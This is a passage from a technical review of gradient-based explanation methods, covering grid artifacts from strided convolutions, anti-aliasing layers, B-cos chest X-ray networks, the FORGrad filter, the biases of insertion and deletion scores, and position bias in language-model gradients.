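Transposing reverses the order of the two steps. Sᵀ first puts each derivative back where its output came from, with zeros at the discarded positions. Bᵀ then blurs the result, using the same kernel because (1, 2, 1) is symmetric.

If a derivative of 1 arrives at every output, the subsampling step alone gives 1, 0, 1, 0. The blur removes this grid by making every position 0.5. Each position that held a 1 keeps 2/4 of it, and each position that held a 0 gets 1/4 from each of its two neighbours.

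This works for any kernel whose odd-numbered and even-numbered weights have the same sum, such as (1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 4, 6, 4, 1).

In a real network, the derivatives vary from one output to the next, so the cancellation is incomplete. If they are independent with variance v, the blur (1, 2, 1)/4 leaves a variance of v/4 at the kept positions and v/8 between them. This is the same 2 : 1 ratio as for an ordinary size-3, stride-2 convolution. The convolution before the blur now has a stride of 1, and it evens this out further in the backward pass. The table gives the typical gradient at the strongest pixels of an image relative to the weakest, for a size-3 convolution with random weights, ignoring ReLUs.

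| Blur before subsampling | Equal derivatives | Independent derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1)/2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 2, 1)/4 | 1 | 1.25 |
| (1, 4, 6, 4, 1)/16 | 1 | 1.06 |

The shortest kernel does best in this table, but it is the same as average-pooling and leaves the same steps between flat areas. The longer kernels give smoother transitions.

The blur removes the grid only if it comes directly before the subsampling. If a network subsamples first and blurs afterwards, the backward pass blurs first and inserts the zeros last, so the grid stays. A blur removes fine detail whatever its cause, so a cleaner gradient alone doesn't prove that the stride caused the grid. Comparing the two orders is a useful control. If the grid disappears with the blur before the subsampling but remains with the same blur after it, the stride is a much more likely cause.

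Max-pooling still sends gradients only to the maxima when a blur is added. In Zhang's anti-aliased version, the values 3, 1, 2 and 0 give the windows (3, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0). If the blur passes back a derivative of 0.5 to each window, the four values receive 0.5, 0, 1 and 0. Which positions receive zero depends on the image.

### Aliasing in the image and grids in the gradient

The same blur therefore reduces aliasing in the forward pass and fills the gaps that subsampling leaves in the backward pass. Aliasing and these gaps are related, but one can occur without the other.

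A plain grey image has no fine detail to alias when a layer subsamples it. The gradient through that layer still has gaps, because convolution and subsampling are linear and their transposes don't depend on the image. Conversely, averaging pairs of pixels gives an even gradient when the incoming derivatives are equal, but it doesn't prevent aliasing. Stripes that repeat every three pixels are too fine for half the resolution, and averaging only halves their strength, so what remains aliases.

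A grid in the gradient is connected to aliasing because it measures how the network would respond if someone added detail that aliases. With the gradient (1, 0, 1, 0), raising the first and third pixels by 0.1 and lowering the other two by 0.1 raises the score by 0.2. This alternating pattern is the finest that the row can hold, and subsampling turns it into a uniform brightening. With the blur, the gradient is 0.5 everywhere and the same change has no effect. Whether anything actually aliases depends on the picture.

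### What the anti-aliasing studies measured

Early convolutional networks used average-pooling, which is a mild blur. Max-pooling and strided convolutions later replaced it, partly because max-pooling was more accurate. Zhang reintroduced blurring in 2019 with BlurPool, a layer that blurs with a fixed kernel and subsamples in one step. On ImageNet, the kernel (1, 4, 6, 4, 1) raised a ResNet50's accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%. The network also predicted the same class for two differently shifted copies of an image in 91.3% of cases, up from 89.2%.

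Azulay and Weiss (2018) cover Zhang's networks in a later version of *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* They found only a small benefit on ImageNet under their own test conditions. For images unlike the training data, a shift of one pixel still had up to a 20% chance of changing the predicted class. In *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2020) had the network compute a separate blur for each location and group of channels. A fixed blur raised a ResNet-101's accuracy on ImageNet from 77.7% to 78.4%, and their method raised it to 79.0%.

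A strided convolution could in principle learn to blur its input. In *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, Ribeiro and Schön (2021) tested whether this happens by comparing the spectra of an ordinary trained ResNet34's feature maps just before and after each of its seven subsampling steps. They counted a frequency as aliased if a component from above the new frequency limit contributed substantially to it. Roughly half of all frequency components were aliased, and the proportion was almost identical for correctly and incorrectly classified images.

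Aliasing therefore doesn't seem to make this network fail. In a second experiment, Ribeiro and Schön trained a small ResNet to tell apart 400 wave patterns of different frequencies. It reached 99.2% accuracy although more than half of its components were aliased. They suggest that the many channels hold enough overlapping information to make up for the distortion in each.

Their result has a consequence for gradients, which they did not examine. A kernel weakens each spatial frequency by the same factor in the forward and backward passes, so if a trained kernel lets fine detail through to the subsampling step, its transpose also lets through the fine pattern that the inserted zeros create. This suggests that the gradients of ordinary trained networks should contain a grid, which agrees with the checkerboards Kim and colleagues found in trained ResNets.

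Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, looked for where a network can't learn to blur. A 1×1 kernel multiplies every frequency by the same number, so the strided 1×1 convolutions on a ResNet's shortcuts can't blur. Adding a fixed blur only there raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.5% to about 77.1%. Blurring at the max-pooling layer and in the main paths as well gave 77.5%. But blurring at every convolution reduced accuracy, in the worst case to about 61%, and blurring at the first 7×7 convolution also reduced it slightly.

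The position of the blur relative to the ReLU affects the gradient. Zhang blurs after the ReLU, so in the backward pass the smoothed gradient then passes through the ReLU's full-resolution on-off pattern, which makes it uneven again. Vasconcelos and colleagues blur before the ReLU, so the smoothed gradient goes straight to the convolution. They name this smoothing as a possible reason for their version's higher accuracy and list it as a confounder, along with the wider area of the image that each unit covers after a blur. A gain in accuracy alone can't distinguish the effect of cleaner features from that of smoother gradients during training.

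Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, argue that ReLUs cause aliasing even without subsampling. Squaring a wave doubles its frequency, and the ReLU behaves roughly like a polynomial of degree four, so it can create frequencies up to four times as high as those in its input. If one treats a feature map as samples of a continuous signal, any of these frequencies too high for the grid alias immediately. Vasconcelos and colleagues agree that ReLUs add high frequencies but regard them as harmless until the next subsampling step.

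To reduce this effect, Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba double the resolution before each ReLU, then blur and return to the original resolution. They also shift each channel so that at least 60% of its values pass the ReLU. On CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet, these changes made networks harder to fool with small perturbations. To illustrate the danger of strides, they describe a simple system that reads only the pixels in even rows and columns. An attacker can concentrate on those pixels and use the others to hide the perturbation.

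These studies measured accuracy, stability under shifts, robustness or the forward signal, but not whether gradients or explanations became cleaner. A published anti-aliased network may still have a grid at the image. Zhang left a ResNet's first strided convolution without a blur to save computation, and Vasconcelos and colleagues did the same because its 7×7 kernel is large enough to learn a blur. However, the grid from that layer should be weak before training.

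### An exact explanation that still shows a grid

*Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, by Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues, does examine explanations. A unit in a B-cos network computes

ŵ · x · |cos(x, ŵ)|ᴮ⁻¹

where ŵ is a weight vector of length 1 and the cosine measures how well the input x lines up with it. The chest X-ray networks use B = 2. For ŵ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (4, 3), the product ŵ · x is 4.8 and the cosine is 0.96, so the output is 4.61.

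For a given input, the factor 0.96 is fixed, so the unit acts like a linear one with weights 0.96 · (0.6, 0.8). The two inputs contribute 2.30 each, and these contributions add up exactly to the output. The whole network also acts linearly for a given input, so a single matrix gives each pixel's contribution to the diagnosis for a particular X-ray. The networks also receive an inverted copy of each image so that black pixels can contribute.

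This matrix differs from the gradient. In the example, the effective weights are (0.58, 0.77) but the derivatives are (0.41, 0.98), because changing x also changes the cosine. The map divides the score exactly among the pixels, but it doesn't predict the effect of small changes to them.

The map of contributions still contains a grid, because the matrix for the whole network is the product of the matrices for its layers, including those that subsample. The contributions are computed by applying the transposed layer matrices in reverse order, much as in backpropagation, so the strided layers insert the same gaps.

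Arya and colleagues instead attribute the grid to aliasing in the forward pass, which distorts the feature maps and therefore the cosines. Aliasing may add to the pattern, but if the transpose argument is right, a grid should appear even for an image without fine detail. Making maps for very smooth images would help separate the two explanations, since aliasing is unlikely to produce a grid there.

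### Two replacements for strided convolution

Arya and colleagues replaced each convolution of stride 2 with a convolution of stride 1 and a separate anti-aliased downsampling step. One version used BlurPool and the other used ASAP, which computes the Fourier transform of a feature map, discards frequencies too high for half the resolution, and transforms the rest back into a smaller map. ASAP also weakens the remaining frequencies gradually towards the cutoff, since a sudden cut would leave ripples. In the backward pass, it fills the discarded frequencies with zeros, so it never creates the fine pattern that BlurPool removes.

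They tested the networks on two collections of chest X-rays in which radiologists had drawn boxes around the abnormalities. The RSNA images are labeled only as pneumonia or no pneumonia, while the VinBigData labels cover 14 findings. They ran the training 15 times for each setting, using five folds (different divisions of the data) and three random seeds. All networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, followed by 30 epochs of training on the X-rays.

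The grid disappears in the published example maps, but Arya and colleagues give no measurement of it. They measured how well the maps match the boxes in two ways. For the overlap score, they rescaled each map, kept the pixels with at least half of its maximum positive value, and divided the area these pixels share with the boxes by the total area covered by either. The second score is the share of all positive evidence that lies inside the boxes. The table gives both scores as percentages, averaged over the 15 runs.

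| Data and network | Overlap: strided | BlurPool | ASAP | Evidence in boxes: strided | BlurPool | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA, ResNet50 | 4.7 | 10.6 | 9.6 | 24.1 | 20.1 | 21.1 |
| RSNA, ConvNeXt-base | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 18.6 | 20.1 | 21.9 |
| VinBigData, ResNet50 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| VinBigData, ConvNeXt-tiny | 2.3 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 11.4 |
| VinBigData, ConvNeXt-base | 1.6 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 13.2 | 16.2 | 13.4 |
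| VinBigData, DenseNet-121 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 7.2 |

The overlap rose in almost every case but stayed low, with a maximum of 10.6%. Arya and colleagues report that both replacements improved the overlap significantly for every combination of data and network. This doesn't fit their figures for ConvNeXt-tiny, where ASAP and the strided network both have 2.3%. The significance tests also treat the 15 runs as independent, although runs on different folds share many of their training images.

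Part of the rise in overlap may come from filling gaps. Suppose a map marks exactly the right region, but a grid leaves only one pixel in four above the threshold. Its overlap is then 25%, and filling in the other pixels would raise it to 100% even though the map already marked the right region. The share of evidence inside the boxes is less sensitive to gaps, and the results for it are mixed. For the ResNet50 on RSNA, this share fell from 24.1% to about 20 or 21% while the overlap doubled.

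Comparing the maps with Grad-CAM supports this reading. When Arya and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the same B-cos networks, its maps had higher overlap than the built-in maps in all 18 combinations of data, network and downsampling. For the strided ResNet50 on RSNA, overlap was 17.3% with Grad-CAM and 4.7% with the built-in map. But the built-in maps had a larger share of their evidence inside the boxes in all 18. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse and smooth, so they fill boxes well, which seems to raise their overlap scores. A fairer test of the redesigned networks would compare their maps with a blurred version of the strided network's map.

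The training procedure also had a large effect. For the strided ResNet50 on RSNA, stronger distortion of the training images raised the overlap from 1.1% to 4.8%. The redesigned networks still had a higher overlap than the strided one under all six training procedures that Arya and colleagues tried on these data. However, the share of evidence inside the boxes fell in five of the six.

The replacements lowered some measures of diagnostic performance but not all. On RSNA, the ResNet50's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 79.2% with BlurPool and 79.9% with ASAP, but the share of pneumonia cases it detected rose from 74.8% to 79.2% and 77.5%, respectively. On VinBigData, its mean average precision, which measures how well it ranks X-rays with a finding above those without, fell from 53.5% to just under 48%. With stronger distortion of the training images, the drop was only about two percentage points.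 With strided convolutions, ConvNeXt-base detected 44.8% of the findings, compared with 40.7% with BlurPool and 31.5% with ASAP.

The pretrained weights came from networks with strided convolutions, which may explain some of these losses. Arya and colleagues also trained networks from random weights on ImageNet, with one seed each. The two replacements reduced the accuracy of the B-cos ResNet50 by 0.9 and 1.5 percentage points, and that of the B-cos DenseNet-121 by 1.0. Zhang's ordinary networks gained accuracy from BlurPool, so its effect on accuracy probably depends on the type of network.

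### The new network is a different model

As with smoothed ReLUs, the cleaner map describes the retrained network, not the one it replaced. A hospital that uses the strided B-cos network therefore still needs the map with the grid, because that map correctly shows how the network divided its score among the pixels.

Herdt and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by making the new network imitate the old one. They replaced each strided convolution except the first with two stride-1 convolutions and a smooth downsampling step between them. They trained each replacement to reproduce the original layer's output and kept the rest of the network fixed. The ResNet34's accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 73.1%, and the ResNet50's from 76.2% to 76.1%. The maps at hidden layers became visibly smoother, and their total variation (the sum of differences between neighbouring pixels) fell.

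Nearly equal outputs on photographs don't guarantee nearly equal gradients, because a gradient also depends on how the network responds to changes that photographs rarely contain. The imitation appears to use its input somewhat differently from the original. Herdt and colleagues tested hidden-layer maps made with DeepLIFT by removing and inserting the highest-ranked pixels. Averaged over the ImageNet networks, the imitations scored 2% better on insertion but 12% worse on deletion, where lower scores are better. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original relies more heavily on the pixels that its strides favour, so removing a few of them does more damage. If so, the grid in the original's map contained correct information about which pixels mattered.

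Replacing a component also changes what the other layers learn. Zhang found that the trained kernels of a VGG network on CIFAR-10 were smoother when the network contained BlurPool, and stronger blurs made them smoother still. A cleaner gradient after retraining can therefore come from the blur itself or from the smoother kernels learned because of it.

Measuring both designs before and after training helps to separate these effects. In the invented example with a size-3, stride-2 convolution, the ratio of strong to weak pixels was about 2.00 before training and 1.42 afterwards. Suppose that adding the blur (1, 2, 1)/4 gives ratios of 1.20 before training and 1.02 afterwards. The drop from 2.00 to 1.20 before training is a direct effect of the blur, because neither network has learned anything. The drop from 1.42 to 1.02 after training also includes any difference in what the two networks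 learned. If the two designs had the same ratio before training and differed only after it, the blur would have affected the gradient entirely through learning.

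## Filtering or averaging the gradient afterwards

Someone who has to explain a network already in use usually can't redesign and retrain it, but they can alter the gradient after computing it or change how backpropagation computes it. Either can give a much cleaner map without changing the network's predictions. Whether the cleaner map explains the network better depends on what the discarded detail was, and the usual scores are a poor way to judge that.

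### Penalising fine detail or rescaling the gradient

Researchers met this problem early on in their work on feature visualisation. This method starts with random noise and changes the image step by step along the gradient of one unit's activation, to find out what the unit responds to. Without further constraints, the image fills with fine patterns that activate the unit strongly but don't occur in photographs. *Feature Visualization* relates these patterns to adversarial examples and names strided convolutions and pooling as an important part of the cause, though it notes that the full cause is unclear.

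One remedy penalises fine detail in the image, either directly or by blurring the image slightly at every step, but this also discourages real edges. The alternative, called preconditioning, weakens the high frequencies of the gradient rather than the image before each step. This changes the path of the optimisation but not which images are optimal.

For example, suppose a unit's activation is −(s − 3)² − (d − 1)², where s is the strength of a coarse pattern and d is the strength of a fine one. The activation is highest at s = 3 and d = 1. Subtracting a penalty of d² moves the best value of d to 0.5. Multiplying the gradient for d by 0.1 instead makes d change more slowly, but it still ends up at 1.

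Real networks have many local optima, so preconditioning can also change which one the image reaches. *Feature Visualization* leaves open how much this matters. Without preconditioning, the images kept improving over exponentially more steps, which suggests that preconditioning mainly saves time. But with every other constraint switched off, preconditioning seemed to reduce the fine patterns.

A saliency map is a single gradient, so the fine detail that filtering removes cannot return in a later step. The argument that filtering leaves the optimum unchanged therefore does not apply.

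### The FORGrad filter

*Saliency strikes back* proposes a filter called FORGrad, which works with any method that uses the input gradient:

1. Compute the gradient and take its Fourier transform.
2. Set all spatial frequencies above a cutoff σ to zero.
3. Transform the result back into an image.
4. Use this filtered gradient in place of the original, for example by multiplying it by the image to get gradient times input.

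The cutoff comes from a faithfulness score that combines two curves. The deletion curve tracks the predicted probability as pixels disappear in the order of the map's ranking, and a small area D under it is good. The insertion curve tracks the probability as pixels appear on a baseline image in the same order, and a large area I is good. The chosen cutoff is

σ* = the σ that maximises the average of I − D

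over 1,280 ImageNet photographs. The candidates run from 224, which means no filtering, down to almost nothing. Each combination of network and explanation method gets its own cutoff.

The table gives the faithfulness scores for a ResNet50 on 1,280 other photographs. Like SmoothGrad, SquareGrad and VarGrad use gradients from noisy copies of the picture, but SquareGrad averages the squared gradients and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients. RISE repeatedly hides random parts of the picture and records how the output changes, without using gradients.

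| Method | Original gradient | Filtered gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| SquareGrad | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | not applied |
| RISE | 0.41 | not applied |

Filtering brought SmoothGrad close to RISE, and filtered SmoothGrad took 48 seconds for 100 images, compared with 626 seconds for RISE. SmoothGrad also gained the most from the filter, so its averaging and the filter's don't duplicate each other. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* explains that adding noise to the image damps fast variation in the network's function. FORGrad instead damps variation between neighbouring pixels of the map.

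SquareGrad and VarGrad have the highest unfiltered scores of all the gradient-based methods, even though they preserve the overlap grid. The grid survives because squares can't cancel when averaged, and its variance can be predicted from the layer list. If the grid were the main problem, both methods should do badly without the filter. The other methods may therefore gain mostly because the filter averages out rapid changes of sign. A ResNet50's 7×7 first convolution leaves only a weak grid at the image anyway.

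Because gradients have signs, it also matters whether we average before or after taking magnitudes. If we average neighbouring pairs in the small network's gradient, (2, −2, −1, 1), and then take magnitudes, we get zero everywhere. If we take magnitudes first and then average, we get (2, 2, 1, 1). *Saliency strikes back* compares filtering the gradient with filtering the finished map. Both gave 0.28 for the plain gradient, but SmoothGrad reached 0.37 with a filtered gradient and 0.32 with a filtered map.

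The filter can be very coarse. In one example with gradient times input, the best cutoff was 10. If this means 10 cycles across a 224-pixel image, the shortest wave the filter keeps is about 22 pixels long. It then removes grids with periods of 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels, along with any response to fur, whiskers or thin stripes.

On a vision transformer, the plain gradient's score rose only from 0.09 to 0.10. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, the score for integrated gradients fell from 0.11 to 0.07. Since "no filtering" is one of the candidates, the chosen cutoff can't lower the score on the photographs used to choose it. The fall therefore means the choice didn't carry over to new photographs.

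### Averaging the backward pass in hidden layers

The grid is strongest in maps computed at hidden layers, where Herdt and colleagues tried to remove it at its source. Two of their three repairs alter the model. One uses trained imitations of the strided layers, and the other averages each strided convolution over shifted inputs.

Their third repair alters only the backward pass. At every strided convolution except the first, it averages four copies of the gradient that the layer passes back, shifted by zero or one pixel along each axis. A row of gradients 2, 1, 2, 1 becomes 1.5 everywhere. The predictions don't change, and the repair needs no training data.

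The table compares each repair with the original network. Total variation is measured on the plain gradient and averaged over four networks. The other scores are for DeepLIFT maps at hidden layers of the ImageNet networks. A higher deletion score is worse.

| Repair | Alters the model | Total variation | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained imitation | Yes | −12.6% | +2.1% | +11.8% |
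| Averaged forward pass | Yes | −21.8% | −7.0% | +44.2% |
| Averaged backward pass | No | −19.5% | +0.8% | +16.2% |

Herdt and colleagues recommend trying the averaged backward pass first and training an imitation only if the maps prove useful. But like guided backpropagation, the averaged backward pass doesn't compute the derivative of the network's output, because it combines the backward rule of a smoothed network with the activations of the original one. It is a milder change than guided backpropagation because it keeps negative gradients, so the map still depends on the layers that distinguish between classes.

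For the two ordinary ResNets, Herdt and colleagues also looked for the best layer and version of the network for each of three gradient-based methods. The best insertion score always came from one of the repairs and the best deletion score from the untouched network.

### Shifting the image instead of blurring the map

A frequency filter can't distinguish a grid from a fine texture the network learned to use. Shifting the image, as in DeepDream, can separate them, because only the texture moves with the image.

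Suppose a network has learned to recognise a fine weave, so its gradient should alternate between 1 and −1 along a row, but a stride doubles the values at every other pixel. The gradient is then (2, −1, 2, −1). If we shift the image by one pixel, compute the gradient and shift the result back, the weave lines up as before, but the stride now doubles the values at the other pixels, which gives (1, −2, 1, −2). The average of the two gradients is (1.5, −1.5, 1.5, −1.5), which preserves the weave without the grid that the stride added.

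Averaging neighbouring pixels of the original gradient instead gives 0.5 everywhere. This removes the weave, and the remaining 0.5 exists only because of the stride. Without the stride, the positive and negative values would cancel. A low-pass filter can therefore remove a learned pattern and keep an effect of the architecture.

*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola et al., 2026) uses such averaging for vision transformers, whose patches leave a grid in pixel-level maps. It first splits the derivative of each layer using the product rule. A layer can be written as a matrix L(X) multiplying the input X, where L(X) also depends on X, so the derivative has one term for L(X) itself and one for the change in L(X). For f(x) = x · x, each term contributes x to the derivative 2x. DAVE keeps the first term and drops the second, which can amplify small fluctuations. This makes its map similar to that of a B-cos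 network and different from the gradient.

DAVE then makes many slightly shifted and rotated copies of the image and adds Gaussian noise to them, as SmoothGrad does. It computes a map for each copy, reverses the shift and rotation, averages the maps and multiplies the average by the image. In the example maps, averaging over shifts and rotations is the step that suppresses the grid. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that the grid contributes to the model's behaviour, but they remove it because it stays much the same from image to image and so carries little information about any one prediction.

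The shifts have to cover the grid's whole period (16 pixels for 16×16 patches), or some of the grid remains. Shifting also doesn't separate architecture from learning in general. The outlines that an untrained ReLU filter leaves in a gradient follow the edges in the image, so they move with it and remain after averaging.

### What a repaired gradient describes

Most of these repairs give the exact gradient of a different function. If P is the FORGrad filter and S the score, the filtered gradient P∇S(x) is the gradient, at z = x, of

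h(z) = S(x + P(z − x))

This function gives the score the network would produce if only the coarse part of any change to the image reached it. Similarly, averaging the plain gradient over noisy copies of the image gives the gradient of the average score over those copies, and the same holds for shifted copies. Naming the function in the caption would keep readers from mistaking the map for the gradient of the original score. The averaged backward pass has no such simple description.

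The part of the gradient that FORGrad removes, r = ∇S − P∇S, is also a true property of the network. For a sharp cutoff, r is orthogonal to the part that remains, so adding a small multiple ηr to the image raises the score by about η‖r‖². The fine patterns in feature visualisation come from repeating this step many times. This effect doesn't show that training produced the detail. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, which smooths its own maps, leaves open whether the detail it averages away reflects learned features.

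### Scores that favour smooth or rough maps

*Saliency strikes back* infers from the higher scores that the high frequencies were noise. But the scores probably depend on a map's texture for other reasons too, in which case the inference doesn't follow.

The top 5% of pixels in a 224×224 image is about 2,500 pixels. A smooth map may put them all in one 50×50 square, which is enough to show a dog's eye and muzzle on the baseline image. A rough map scatters them as isolated dots, which show nothing recognisable. The smooth map therefore does better on insertion, even if both maps are equally right about which pixels matter. The rough map does better on deletion, because removing scattered dots spoils the texture of the whole picture, while removing a square leaves most of it intact.

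*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports this trade-off for HSIC, which measures the effect of hiding patches of an image. As the patches got smaller and the maps sharper, the deletion score improved from 0.097 to 0.090, but the insertion score worsened from 0.40 to 0.34. The paper attributes RISE's strong insertion scores to its spread-out maps.

*Saliency strikes back* includes a control for such biases. It scores 1,000 random maps that each contain a smooth blob at a random place, and 1,000 in which the blob's pixels are scattered over the image. It also uses μFidelity, which hides random sets of pixels and measures how well the drop in the output correlates with the map's values for those pixels.

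| Map | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion | μFidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.127 | 0.316 | 0.189 | 0.39 |
| Random blob | 0.205 | 0.187 | −0.018 | 0.14 |
| Scattered pixels | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.041 | 0.31 |

μFidelity clearly favours rough maps, which *Saliency strikes back* gives as the reason why FORGrad hardly changed it. Deletion does too, and by that score the plain gradient is only slightly better than random dots. The combined score shows no preference for smooth maps in this control. However, a blob at a random place often misses the object, and then its smoothness can't help. A blob in the middle of each picture, or the blurred gradient of an untrained network, would be a harder test.

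The separate insertion and deletion scores fit the idea that smoothness itself helps. When noise replaced the removed pixels, filtering raised insertion for six of the seven gradient-based methods but made deletion slightly worse for five of them. For the plain gradient, insertion rose from 0.27 to 0.37 and deletion from 0.08 to 0.09. Herdt and colleagues found the same pattern with their trained imitation and averaged backward pass.

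The size of the gain also depends on what replaces the removed pixels. When noise was used instead of a constant value, SmoothGrad's gain shrank from 0.14 to 0.03 and that of integrated gradients from 0.07 to 0.01, though VarGrad now gained 0.04. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, lists the replacement among the choices that affect such scores, along with the size of the removed regions and whether the score tracks the predicted or the correct class.

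Retraining the network after removing pixels doesn't avoid the problem. In the ROAR benchmark, researchers remove the pixels a map ranks highest from the training images, train a new network, and treat lower accuracy as a sign of a better map. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that blurrier maps tend to score better. They can do so even when the blur comes from a processing step that doesn't use the model and so can't add information about what the network learned.

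Blurring can also produce demonstrable errors. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) tested maps on grids of pictures from different classes. Blurring the finished maps for integrated gradients and gradient times input put more of the attribution in the correct picture, mainly for networks without batch normalisation, and usually worked better than SmoothGrad. But in a second test, the network was wired so that a class score could depend on only one picture in the grid. The blurred maps did worse there because attribution leaked into neighbouring pictures that could not have affected the score.

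### Later comparisons with FORGrad

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, applied FORGrad to three methods and found smaller gains. Scores rose from 0.294 to 0.308 for the plain gradient, from 0.374 to 0.407 for integrated gradients, and from 0.343 to 0.354 for Grad-SHAP, a relative of integrated gradients. They attribute these results to a ResNet50, but the unfiltered scores equal their averages over four networks, so the filtered scores are probably averages too. The four networks include a ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, which may explain part of the difference from the original gains.

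The paper's own method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to produce maps that score well on insertion and deletion. It averaged 0.494 on the same score, well above the filtered gradients. Because Ra-NEM optimises the score directly, this result is better evidence of how high the score can go than of whether the maps are right.

Møller and colleagues also suggest that smooth maps suit some networks and not others. On the ResNet50, RISE, which makes smooth maps, scored 0.568 and integrated gradients scored 0.397. RISE scored lower than integrated gradients on the vision transformer (0.336 to 0.456) and on the ConvNeXt. A scoring bias towards smooth maps can't by itself explain this reversal, so the network's response to partly hidden pictures must matter too. A filter that helps on one architecture therefore needs a new test on the next.

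Yavari and colleagues argue against FORGrad but do not run it. They object that a low-pass filter can't emphasise fine detail, and emphasising it worked best for two of their five networks.

Yavari and colleagues' tuning experiment is their most useful result for judging FORGrad. They used a shortened insertion test to choose the balance between coarse and fine detail for each image, much as FORGrad uses insertion and deletion to choose its cutoff. Insertion scores rose on all five networks. They also checked the maps against boxes drawn around the objects, using two measures on each network. Only three of the ten comparisons improved significantly, and one got worse. On Inception-v3, insertion rose from 0.531 to 0.554 while the share of attribution inside the boxes fell from 76.5% to 75.7%. A faithful map may highlight relevant background outside a box, so this doesn't prove that the tuned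 maps are wrong. Still, a higher insertion score is weak evidence for a filter chosen to raise that score, and they recommend an independent check for any method tuned on insertion.

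## Running untrained controls on language models and internal features

A language model's architecture determines which words can influence which others, and this alone can make the gradient larger for some words. Its gradients contain no overlap grid, because it has no strides or pooling. Researchers have seldom measured the architecture's effect by computing gradients on untrained language models. They have more often used untrained models to test findings about internal features, and the results depend heavily on what they measured.

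### Position effects in the gradient

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a vector called an embedding. A gradient attribution scores a token by the length of the output's gradient with respect to the token's embedding. Most language models use causal attention, in which each layer updates a token's vector with a weighted average over that token and the tokens before it.

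Training makes the attention weights depend on the text. Before training they are nearly equal, so each token's influence is easy to calculate. In a prompt of four tokens, one attention layer gives every token a quarter of the influence on the last one. A second layer averages the results of the first. The first token went into all four of those results and the last token into only one, so the first token counts for more. Skip connections restore the last token's influence by letting its vector pass straight through. In the table, α is the share of each layer's output that comes from attention.

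| Influence on the last token's final vector | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attention layer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two attention layers | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Two layers with skip connections, α = ½ | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) extends this calculation to any length and depth, and compares the result with the gradient in an untrained Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with 24 layers. In prompts of 2,048 tokens, the gradient was large for the earliest tokens and the very last one, and small in between. Removing the model's rotary position encoding, which marks positions by rotating the vectors that determine the attention weights, hardly changed this pattern. In an untrained model these vectors are random and have no preferred direction, so rotating them makes no difference on average.

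The formula and the measured curve have a rank correlation of 0.99. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any curve that falls steadily from the first token and jumps at the last would rank the positions the same way.

The pretrained model's gradient had the same overall shape as the untrained model's, but training raised the ratio of its highest to lowest values from about 100 to about 1,000. Training also spread the peak at the last token over the final 10 to 15% of the prompt. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the pretrained model's gradient spiked where one excerpt met the next, and the untrained model's did not. A high gradient at the start or end of a prompt is therefore weak evidence of learning, but the spikes at document boundaries are learned.

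Chowdhury describes the middle of the prompt as a dead zone whose influence shrinks factorially with depth. This is true for attention without skip connections. With skip connections, many paths go through only one or two attention layers, and these paths spread influence more evenly. For α = 0.1 and 24 layers, the formula gives a token halfway through the prompt a little under half of an even share. For α = ½, the U shape disappears. A typical path goes through 12 attention layers, each of which divides the position by about 2.7, so nearly all the influence goes to the first token.

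The profile therefore depends on the scale of the weights, which training can change. A control with freshly initialised weights may have a different profile from one with shuffled trained weights, because only shuffling keeps the trained weights' scale.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, studied gradients in ten pretrained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They predicted how influence is spread across the prompt in each model from its depth, attention mask, position encoding and balance between attention and skip connections. Matching the predicted spread to the measured one required moving influence by an average of 9% of the prompt's length, compared with 60% when they fixed the balance at one half. However, they measured the balance in the trained models, and for half of them also used averages of the trained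 attention, so the close match doesn't show what the architecture would produce without training.

A comparison of model designs supports the view that architecture contributes to position bias. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports that models with a causal mask and no position encoding developed a bias toward early tokens, whether the training data was biased toward the first, middle or last position. Models without the mask showed no such position bias.

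### Running a gradient control on a language model

The randomised-weight test is unlikely to reveal a position profile, because two attributions can disagree on individual words and still both give more weight to the start of the prompt. Explanations of the language model BERT changed as soon as its top layer was randomised, but that change does not rule out a shared profile. Averaging each position's share of the gradient over many prompts, in the trained model and in several untrained ones, would show any profile they share.

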